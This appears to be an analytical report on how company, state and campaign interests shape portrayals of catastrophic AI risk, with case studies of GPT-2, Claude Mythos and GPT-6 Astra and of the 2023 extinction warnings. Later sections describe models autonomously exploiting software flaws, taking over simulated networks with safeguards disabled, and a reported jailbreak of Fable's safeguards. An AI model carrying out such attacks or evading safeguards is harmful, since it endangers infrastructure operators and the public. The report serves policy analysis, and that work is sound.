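# How state and industry interests shape the way catastrophic AI risk is described

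## Framing, securitisation and regulatory capture

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death, very large damage or a lasting loss of human control. Extinction risk is its extreme form. Most people who describe this risk in public have a stake in how others understand it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier models, the most capable general systems of their time, and they need customers, investors and tolerable laws. Nvidia and other chipmakers sell hardware to these companies. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want to have the technology and keep it from rivals. Legislators answer to voters, and campaign groups depend on donors who share their fears or hopes. Some researchers study present harms, the damage that AI systems already do through bias, fraud, surveillance, job loss or copyright infringement, and they compete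 with all these groups for attention.

A description of a danger can be true even if the people promoting it have a stake in it. A drug company that warns of an epidemic, for example, may be right. Political scientists and economists have useful tools for explaining why one description of a danger prevails over another, but not for finding out whether the danger is real.

### One attack, three descriptions

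Suppose a criminal group uses a commercial AI model to find a flaw in a water company's software and cuts off a city's supply for two days.

A consumer lawyer calls the attack a product fault. The developer released a model whose safeguards failed, much as a carmaker might sell a car with bad brakes, so the lawyer asks for repairs, damages and testing before release. In the United States, these demands go to the courts and the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices unfair business practices.

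A defence official who has learned that the group works from a hostile country calls the model an enemy weapon. The remedies are then export controls on advanced chips, secrecy around the strongest models and faster work on domestic cyber forces, with the defence department and the intelligence agencies in the lead. The developer, a defendant in the lawyer's account, is a national supplier in this one.

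An AI safety researcher reads the logs and notices that the model planned most of the break-in without instructions. The researcher sees the attack as a step towards loss of control, and the water company as hardly relevant. The researcher wants limits on training stronger models, outside inspection and an agreement between states. A government AI institute would do that work, or an international body that does not yet exist.

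Social scientists call this framing, which means presenting an issue so that certain causes, victims and remedies stand out and others recede. All three accounts can be true of the same attack, so people have a lot of room to favour the one that suits their interests. The developer would probably rather deal with the defence official than with the lawyer. An intelligence agency gains money and authority if the official's account is accepted. But the official may believe all of it, and a listener could not tell from the wording alone.

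### How an issue becomes a matter of security

When the official calls the model an enemy weapon, the official is asking for powers that governments do not normally have, as well as a change of department. Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in 1998, and their approach is known as the Copenhagen School. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) explains the theory's terms and then applies them to a set of American texts.

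A securitising actor claims that something valued, the referent object, faces an existential threat, and asks an audience to accept exceptional measures in response. In the water case, an intelligence chief (the actor) might tell parliament (the audience) that foreign AI could bring down the country (the referent object), and ask for authority to take over private models without a court order. Theorists call this a securitising move. Securitisation follows if parliament is persuaded. It can also happen through practice, with few speeches, when agencies begin to handle an issue as a threat.

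Securitisation theory explains how people are persuaded that something is a security threat. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out, a successful securitising move shows that the portrayal convinced people, but not whether the state was ever in danger. Calling a claim "securitised" therefore doesn't refute it, since Parliament may have accepted a true claim. Finding out whether AI could disable a water system requires asking engineers. Wæver worried in 1993 that states could exploit the language of security to extend their power without good reason.

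Buzan and Wæver later used the term macrosecuritisation for cases in which the referent object, the thing to protect, is humanity as a whole rather than a state. The safety researcher's account of the water attack comes close to this. Such efforts have a poor record. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report the political scientist Nathan Sears's view that past attempts failed mainly because great powers put national power ahead of common survival once they saw a danger in terms of their rivalry. Buzan and Wæver offered as a reason that humanity, unlike a nation, has no clear "other" to define itself against.

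Measures taken for national security can still improve global security. A government that fears biological attack on its own soil might require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make every other country a little safer too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that states gave up biological weapons programmes for reasons of national interest before they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. They add that if the US government forces companies to guard their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI system, against Chinese theft, criminals will find them harder to steal as well. In other cases, national and global security conflict. A state that treats AI as the key to military advantage will spend more, take less care and find agreements harder to reach, and in the extreme case a rival might bomb its data centres before it gains that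 advantage. On this account, the choice of referent object matters less than whether a government puts the threat from the technology or the threat from the adversary first.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a scheme from Rhinard and colleagues that distinguishes two kinds of security talk, threat logic and risk logic, and separates both from ordinary politics.

| | Threat logic | Risk logic | Ordinary politics |
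|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that government can measure and adjust |
| What the speaker wants | Defence against an outside threat | Better management and more resilience | The best trade-off with other goods |
| What the audience must allow | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precaution and safety margins | Compromise |

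Someone using threat logic usually names an adversary and says that time is short, while someone using risk logic talks about causes, monitoring and prevention, often with no enemy in view. The difference matters in practice because a good deal of AI policy needs no emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that a duty to report large training runs and test results resembles what governments already ask of drug makers and the aviation industry. They think that a system in which the state registers, monitors and controls every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitisation first. They prefer risk logic, arguing that it supports longer-lasting and more cooperative policy. This is a political judgement, and a reader who thinks the danger is close and severe could reasonably reject it.

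### Who benefits from the rules

Economists have asked who profits once a rule exists. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation, and that the state designs and runs it mainly for their benefit. An industry can want four things from government: money, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products (such as margarine, for butter producers) and fixed prices. Stigler thought an industry would usually prefer control over entry to money, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then take a share of it. American oil refiners, for example, had obtained import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Half that sum in cash would have suited the industry equally well, but refiners would have had to share it with every new entrant.

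From this he predicted that every industry with enough political power to use the state would try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also ran a statistical test on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, and found that they matched the interests of farmers and railways. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

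Later writers turned this into the theory of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article. He also did not hold that politics always favours the biggest firms, though people who cite him against large AI companies tend to omit this. Small companies have votes and friends in the legislature, and in the oil quotas of 1959 the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, against 3.8 per cent for the largest.

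Stigler had less to say than the economist Bruce Yandle about the sincere people who often campaign for the same rules. While reviewing federal regulations in the 1970s, Yandle expected businesses to welcome help against costly rules, but found that some feared the rules would be removed. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers support them because their legal competitors close for the day. The two groups need never meet, and the regulator is content with a rule that is easy to enforce.

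The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI. It casts safety campaigners as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers, while granting that many of the campaigners are sincere. Its account of the companies' motive is plausible. Five or six companies have traded the technical lead, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80 per cent since 2023. Firms under that pressure have reason to want a barrier to new competitors. But the institute describes only a motive and a mechanism, and identifies no AI rule that incumbents demonstrably won this way. It also prefers private governance to public regulation, so it has an interest in making this argument, just as a company may have a commercial interest in warning about AI.

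*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) discusses California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Legislators rushed the act through to head off a strict privacy measure that a wealthy property developer had threatened to put to a popular vote. Lobbyists and industry insiders supplied some of the act's language and softened it. Large firms could absorb the cost of compliance better than small ones. Dickinson does not accuse anyone of bad faith, and accepts that the law expanded users' rights. The case only partly fits the theory that large firms seek strict regulation to keep out competitors. The big companies gained an advantage over small rivals, but they worked to weaken the rule, and a firm trying to keep competitors out would not usually lobby for weaker regulation.

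### Why a match is not proof

Two Harvard scholars, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, have done the most to make arguments about regulatory capture more rigorous. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, says that several generations of research have shown that what regulators do correlates with what industry wants, but that few of those studies have shown capture. The correlation can have other causes. Regulators may be representing constituents who work in the industry, or weighing real differences between firms, and sometimes the industry and the public want the same thing.

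The history of American radio shows that it can be a mistake to infer regulatory capture from the fact that an industry benefits. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Scholars long treated the decision as a clear case of favouring existing stations, which gained from the scarcity. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* summarises a later study of the records, which found essentially no evidence that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. They had little need to, because every major group, from listeners to manufacturers, backed the commission.

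A compromising document can be weaker evidence of regulatory capture than it seems. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president, in a letter that is still quoted, not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. He reasoned that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and would become friendlier to the railroads over time. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that the letter records the forecast of one man with a stake in the outcome, and that claims about how the commission behaved need separate evidence. Leaked emails from AI companies should be read the same way, as evidence of what their writers wanted or expected rather than of what regulators did.

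Moss and Carpenter add two distinctions that matter for AI. The first is between pressure to extend regulation and pressure to weaken or remove it. Companies today probably push to weaken or remove rules far more often, and Moss and Carpenter call this corrosive capture when it succeeds. The second distinction is between weak and strong capture. Let *B* be the benefits of a rule, *K* its costs and *C* the loss that industry influence causes. The rule is worth having if *B* − *K* is at least some threshold *η*. Capture of such a rule is weak if *B* − *K* − *C* still reaches *η*, and strong if it falls below. With benefits of 100, costs of 60 and a threshold of zero, the rule is still worth keeping if influence wastes 30, but does net harm if influence wastes 50. Proof that companies had shaped an AI law in their favour would therefore not, by itself, be a reason to repeal it.

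### What AI policy specialists have reported

Most evidence about industry influence on AI policy is private, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked insiders about it. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others, mostly in the United States. None of the experts then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The lead interviewer showed them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

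Agenda-setting, meaning attempts to decide which problems and remedies policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Examples included telling officials that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China and promoting a company's own safety policy as the model for law. Advocacy, meaning lobbying in meetings, dinners and briefings, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which companies shape research through money and computing power, came up in 10, and information management, such as withholding what a model was trained on, came up in nine. The prestige of technical experts and executives came up in seven, as did influence over the media.

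These figures record expert opinion. They show which channels a small, non-random group considered important, and an expert who names agenda-setting has not measured what it achieved. Harder numbers exist for effort: Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. That too says nothing about how many votes or clauses the lobbyists changed. (Abeba Birhane and colleagues later took another route and catalogued 249 instances of what they class as capture.)

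Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and most feared that industry would bring about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One doubted that legal barriers mattered much when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another did not think developers were aiming for this yet, because they still had to make their products profitable, though that reason is weaker now than in early 2024. But a former congressional staffer described how large firms could gain from strict-looking rules that wrote their existing practice into law, since they would spend nothing new while competitors had to catch up. Wei and colleagues observe that companies accuse one another of capture when it suits them.

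### Three claims about company warnings

Critics who distrust AI companies' talk of catastrophe usually make one of three claims, and often run them together. They predict different things.

The advertising claim is that companies stress danger because it makes their products look powerful, and so worth buying. If this is the motive, warnings should cluster around product launches and fundraising, come with boasts about capability, and fade when they start to frighten customers away. This motive would not easily explain why a company gave up substantial sales because of its own warning, unless it recovered the money later through reputation. A warning near a launch does not by itself show this motive, since a company that had honestly found a new danger in a new model would also announce it then.

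According to the distraction claim, talk of catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms. This claim about effects could hold even if everyone who warns of catastrophe is sincere. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) shows why people find it persuasive by comparing three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects misaligned superintelligence to destroy humanity, wants an international halt or strict control. The investor Marc Andreessen wants growth that regulation doesn't slow. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which puts marginalised communities first, wants the freedom to refuse harmful systems altogether. A legislator who took up one of these programmes would have little use for the other two. But a close reading of one text per camp can establish only that the camps disagree about priorities, not that one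 has taken resources from another. Establishing that would require evidence that money, hearings or laws aimed at present harms shrink, or grow more slowly than they otherwise would, as concern about catastrophe rises. Public attention to present harms and to catastrophe may also grow at the same time.

The capture claim, which derives from Stigler and Yandle, is that companies stress danger to obtain rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. If the claim is right, established developers will ask for licences, costly tests or other duties that newcomers cannot afford, the newcomers will object, and the established firms will maintain their support once a general idea becomes a bill with penalties. A law that applies only to the largest developers counts against the claim, as does a company that warns of catastrophe in public but lobbies against binding rules in private. Such a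 company may well be acting from self-interest, but its interest is in avoiding regulation, and if it succeeded, the correct term would be corrosive capture.

### Four questions to ask of each case

Testing such claims requires evidence beyond the warning itself, and a good place to start is whether the interest came before the framing. A researcher who wrote about loss of control years before joining a company did not get the idea from the company's shareholders. Money can still affect how loudly the researcher repeats the idea, and investors can choose to fund people whose beliefs suit them.

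Comparing actors helps show whether interests drive descriptions of AI risk when dates cannot settle the question. If they do, companies that sell similar products under similar laws should describe the risk similarly, and a company's description should change when its business does. If two firms with nearly the same incentives describe the danger in opposite ways, something else explains the difference, perhaps their founders' convictions or the people they hire. The comparison should also include governments and campaign groups. An official who denies a danger while seeking investment has as clear an interest as an executive who proclaims it.

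Actions that require a sacrifice, such as delaying a release, refusing a contract or supporting a bill that would bind the speaker, are better evidence of what a speaker believes than statements are. Wei and colleagues report that many industry players who favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so lobbying records and draft amendments are often better evidence than testimony. A mismatch between words and conduct need not mean that the warning is false. A company may believe in a danger and still race towards it because it expects its rivals to do so.

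The last question is whether the framing changed the outcome. Scholars of the 1927 radio decision identified a beneficiary and a favourable ruling, but did not ask what the commission would have done if the broadcasters had kept quiet. For AI, the answer usually has to come from the order of events, what officials had already planned, and successive drafts of a law or contract, which show whose wording was added and whose was removed.

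## Models called too dangerous to release: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos in 2026

The advertising claim is easiest to test when a company calls its own model dangerous and then has to decide who may use it. OpenAI faced that decision in February 2019 with GPT-2, which continued any text a user typed in, and Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at breaking into software. Journalists described both models as too dangerous to release, but the phrase appears in neither company's announcement. OpenAI published a smaller model, and Anthropic gave the full Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

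### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), along with the training data and training code. It published a much smaller version and a technical paper. OpenAI said it was worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. These harms are serious but not catastrophic, and OpenAI did not suggest otherwise.

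The announcement was more tentative than its later reputation suggests. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and expected that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. It hoped to give the field time to discuss when to publish, as biologists and computer security researchers had long done. It also acknowledged that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on familiar subjects only about half of its samples were reasonable.

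The post announcing GPT-2 was still good publicity. It reported record scores on several language tests, described the model's samples as being of "unprecedented quality" and ended with a note that OpenAI was hiring. OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because of possible misuse, but TechCentral.ie, in *AI fake text generator hobbled over fear of 'malicious applications'*, wrote that the model's capability was "so impressive" that OpenAI had decided to release only a limited version. The simplest charge of hype is that withholding a model in this way advertises its quality. Critics later used the term "criti-hype" for warnings that make the technology they warn about sound impressive. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists it among the terms that researchers on present harms have used to dismiss talk of catastrophe. An essay in The Gradient,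 *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defended OpenAI's decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make, at a time when people relied on social media more than ever for the truth.

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing increasingly large versions of GPT-2 and allowing time after each to see how people used it. MIT Technology Review put the February version at 8 per cent of the full model's size and the next at roughly a quarter. Partners in AI and security research received the larger versions early. Before each step OpenAI considered how easily different users could produce coherent text, how soon other groups would copy the model and whether anyone was misusing it.

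In February, OpenAI promised to discuss its release strategy again within six months, and in August it published a report. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's partners found that GPT-2's output could be as credible as *New York Times* articles and was very hard to detect. OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions then available, and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. OpenAI released the full model that November.

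The finding about misuse is weaker than it sounds because it concerned the smaller versions, and deceptive uses of them would have been hard to catch if the partners were right about detection. The slow release may also have prevented some abuse. But the five replications limit how much protection the delay could have provided, and they support OpenAI's prediction that others would catch up.

OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, but it needed to recruit staff and would soon need investors. It set up a profit-seeking arm in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. The timing fits the advertising claim. However, OpenAI had written in its charter almost a year earlier that safety and security concerns would probably reduce what it published, so it did not invent the policy for GPT-2's launch.

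### Mythos Preview and its first users

Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 post, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, the company announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos, that could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to make it generally available.

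Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

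Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic also said the model had combined several Linux flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

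Outsiders can check these flaws because Anthropic reported them to the software's maintainers, who fixed them. For many of the others, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which committed it to details it could not yet safely reveal. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that doesn't reveal its contents but lets anyone confirm later that the document existed and hasn't been changed. Until Anthropic revealed the details, outsiders largely had to trust its claim that it had found thousands of flaws.

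Although few people could use the model, its model card, a technical account of its abilities and risks, was public. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, also from DeepLearning.AI, notes that the card ran to 244 pages and was Anthropic's first for a model it was not selling. Outside researchers could use the card, as could security chiefs at large companies without access, who now knew what their competitors were testing.

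### What Anthropic gained

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the roughly 50 initial partners in the restricted release had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The same announcement promoted Claude Security, a new product that scans code using Anthropic's publicly available models. The $100 million in credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because it set the price itself, and offering free usage before charging published prices is a common way to win business customers.

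Anthropic also reported continuing discussions with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive uses. It argued that such abilities were one more reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI, and named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks. This argument follows threat logic, with adversaries and a shortage of time, and it suits an American developer because the remedy includes more American AI. But the same document asked for an independent body to take over large projects of this kind, which would reduce Anthropic's control of them.

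It is harder to establish how much money the publicity brought in. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 after a year of strong interest in its models, but the sequence of announcements does not separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of having a very capable model. Anthropic also did not entirely choose when the publicity began, because the model first came to light in March through a leak that *Fortune* reported (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

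The price list is also consistent with a more mundane explanation for the restriction. At $125 per million output tokens, the model may have been too expensive to offer to everyone in April, whatever its dangers. Either safety concerns or a shortage of computing power would have been a reason to restrict access.

### One model, two products

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and knew of no other developer that had. A week later, it put a model of the same class on general sale. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) included a photo caption saying that the company had at first thought the model too dangerous to release, so the earlier warning helped introduce the new product.

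Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model. Fable passed sensitive cybersecurity questions to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model that cost half as much. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to the Glasswing partners.

When Anthropic wrote that adequate safeguards did not exist, testers had already spent weeks attacking Fable's safeguards, by the company's account. The public record is consistent with two explanations. Anthropic may have meant a higher standard than Fable met, since it said at the launch that perfect protection was probably impossible. Or it may have relaxed its standard once a product was ready.

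The reputation for danger began to hurt Anthropic three days after the launch, when the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national from both models, including its own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched them off for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials apparently believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, which public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find, and that Fable's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already on the market. The software developer Willison (2026) linked to the statement and called the order "nuts".

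Anthropic stressed danger in April and played it down in June, when danger threatened its sales, as one would expect if the advertising claim were true. But the two statements do not contradict each other, because the April warning was about a model without Fable's safeguards, and a firm can sincerely think it has made a dangerous product safe enough to sell. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders cannot tell whether the April publicity contributed to the order. In the June statement, Anthropic also mentioned a smaller sacrifice. It had begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks, a policy it said "carries real costs for us with customers".

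The government later lifted the controls. In October Anthropic opened a scheme with three levels of access for security professionals, and by November it routinely sold public and restricted versions of its models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as "the same underlying model". Anyone could buy Fable, but security teams and life scientists had to apply for Mythos, which cost about a third of the April price per token. The same page advertises a score of 76.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2 on a test of simulated cyberattacks, against 67.6 per cent for the cheaper Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Regulators could take the Mythos score as a warning, but it could also encourage security firms to apply for access.

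OpenAI made a similar choice in September with GPT-6 Astra. The National's *OpenAI unveils world's most intelligent model Astra with cyber security in focus* (2026) reports the company's claim that Astra could do "anything you can do on a computer" and its plan to release the model first to a limited set of organisations. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), the public version would repair flaws but refuse to write even a demonstration attack, while the full version went first to the US government and companies already in a trusted-access programme. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors with similar incentives, and they adopted similar schemes. They may have seen the same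 danger, or OpenAI may have noticed that restricting access had not hurt Anthropic commercially.

### What outside testers found

The best independent check comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. Its two most relevant tests differed a good deal.

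| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Results published | April 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, with no deliberately planted way in |
| Active defenders | None | None |
| Starting point | Access to the network | Access to the network, plus extra access through a setup error |
| Complete takeovers | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: all 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

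The AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a test range where the attack takes 32 steps. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 per cent of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025. It got stuck in the ordinary office network of a second range, which imitates industrial equipment, and failed to complete it. The institute said it could not tell whether the model could break into a well-defended system, because the ranges had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms.

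These results support part of what Anthropic claimed, that Mythos Preview was ahead of other models and could attack without help. But the test did not examine the thousands of flaws in real software, and success against a weak network falls far short of showing that the model surpasses nearly all human experts. Its lead was short, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of the simulations, according to the AI Security Institute. A later version of Mythos Preview then took over The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts and was the first model to clear both ranges, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

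Zero Energy was a much harder target. Its designers had reviewed the network's security, and the models had to find routes that nobody had planted. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both did so without human help in every completed run. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing.

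The test conditions favoured the attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the testers had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results do not describe the version on public sale. Thesis9 adds that nobody was watching the network and that the setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The runs are therefore weaker evidence than intended of how it would gain its first access. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed every time, which suggests that the task was far from easy. The security firm Irregular, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also found a large improvement on tests that include real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the firm's hard challenges, against 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the top category.

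The December test did not include an Anthropic model, so it cannot confirm what Anthropic says about Mythos 5.2. It lends some support to the company's June forecast that many other developers would reach the level of Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, since at least one had clearly passed it. The institute also has an interest in the result, because a body that tests for dangers matters more when it finds some. But it published the failures and the setup error along with the successes, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises on defence against hacking, took the result seriously. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the agency's advice that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

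### When a true warning sells

The ability to find security flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so a company that warns about a model with this ability inevitably advertises it too. GPT-2's fluency similarly made it useful to both novelists and spammers. So even if a warning attracted customers, that is weak evidence that the company issued it to attract them.

Forgone revenue is better evidence. OpenAI gave up none in 2019, because it was not selling GPT-2. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the general market for nine weeks, during which OpenAI released a model that had beaten one of the same institute's simulations. Anthropic probably did sacrifice revenue, but it had paying partners, gained new contacts and may have been short of computing power, all of which weaken this evidence. The retention of customer data is similar evidence, but the only account of what it cost comes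 from Anthropic.

Outside evidence supports the 2026 warning more strongly than the 2019 one. Partners and imitators confirmed that GPT-2 could write convincing text, but OpenAI did not see the wave of abuse it feared during the months when it was looking. A government tester confirmed a jump in ability in Mythos Preview within days of the announcement, and software maintainers fixed flaws that the model had found.

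It is much harder to learn whether a company behaves the same way in private. Anthropic's private reports to software maintainers are some evidence, because the public could not see that work at the time and the recipients could later confirm it. Internal records of models that a company delayed without announcing the delay would be much stronger evidence.

According to Bristow and colleagues, people fundamentally disagree about whether AI companies benefit from directing attention to existential risk. A good study of demand would have to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the capability. It could show corporate buyers identical test scores with and without a statement of danger, or track orders and share prices after warnings that came with no new model. GPT-2 and Claude Mythos don't allow such a comparison, because OpenAI and Anthropic each announced the danger and the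 achievement on the same day. The effect might also depend on the kind of danger, since a bank may pay for a model that can break into computers but has no use for one that ignores its instructions.

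## The extinction warnings of 2023

In the spring of 2023, some of the best-known people in AI warned the public that the technology might end human civilisation. Unlike the warnings about GPT-2 and Claude Mythos, these did not accompany the announcement of a new model, so critics relied more on the distraction claim, that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, than on the advertising claim.

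### From an open letter to the European Parliament

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The signatories asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They also asked about propaganda and the automation of jobs, and they wanted new regulators and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. No leading laboratory paused, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

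On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that his worst fear was that the industry would do the world serious harm. He proposed a new federal agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw a licence from a company that broke its safety standards, and independent auditors would check compliance. Licensing controls entry to a market, which Stigler expected established firms to want. But Altman also asked Congress not to hold back smaller companies, open-source models and small-scale research, and a high threshold would have applied to OpenAI before most of its rivals. Congress never created the agency, so OpenAI never had to show whether it would accept a licence with penalties. During the same months, OpenAI was lobbying in Brussels for lighter duties under the EU's AI Act.

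The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* followed on 30 May. Its signatories declared in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center, an American non-profit, said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might make it easier. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. So did Bengio, Bill Gates and Microsoft's chief technology officer, as well as a member of Congress and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had just left Google to speak freely about the danger. The statement required no action from its signatories, unlike the proposed pause, which would have set the leading companies' work back by six months.

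In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament. Kayser-Bril (2026) points out in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that seconds later she praised the voluntary rules American companies had designed. She also urged legislators to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. By then the question of extinction had also reached the White House and 10 Downing Street, according to *Big bang, low bar*. In November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

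### What witnesses and senators took for granted

Altman's appearance opened a series of six hearings on AI oversight that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sorted the 15 hours of testimony into themes to find which ideas witnesses and senators shared. After three hearings on rules and legislation, the subcommittee held one on the future of journalism, one on election deepfakes and one with insiders from AI companies. The journalism and deepfake hearings, both held after the extinction warnings, focused on present harms.

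Nearly everyone assumed that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer or solve climate change, but senators often dropped such qualifications when they repeated claims about AI's benefits. Russell, who had signed the pause letter, estimated the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

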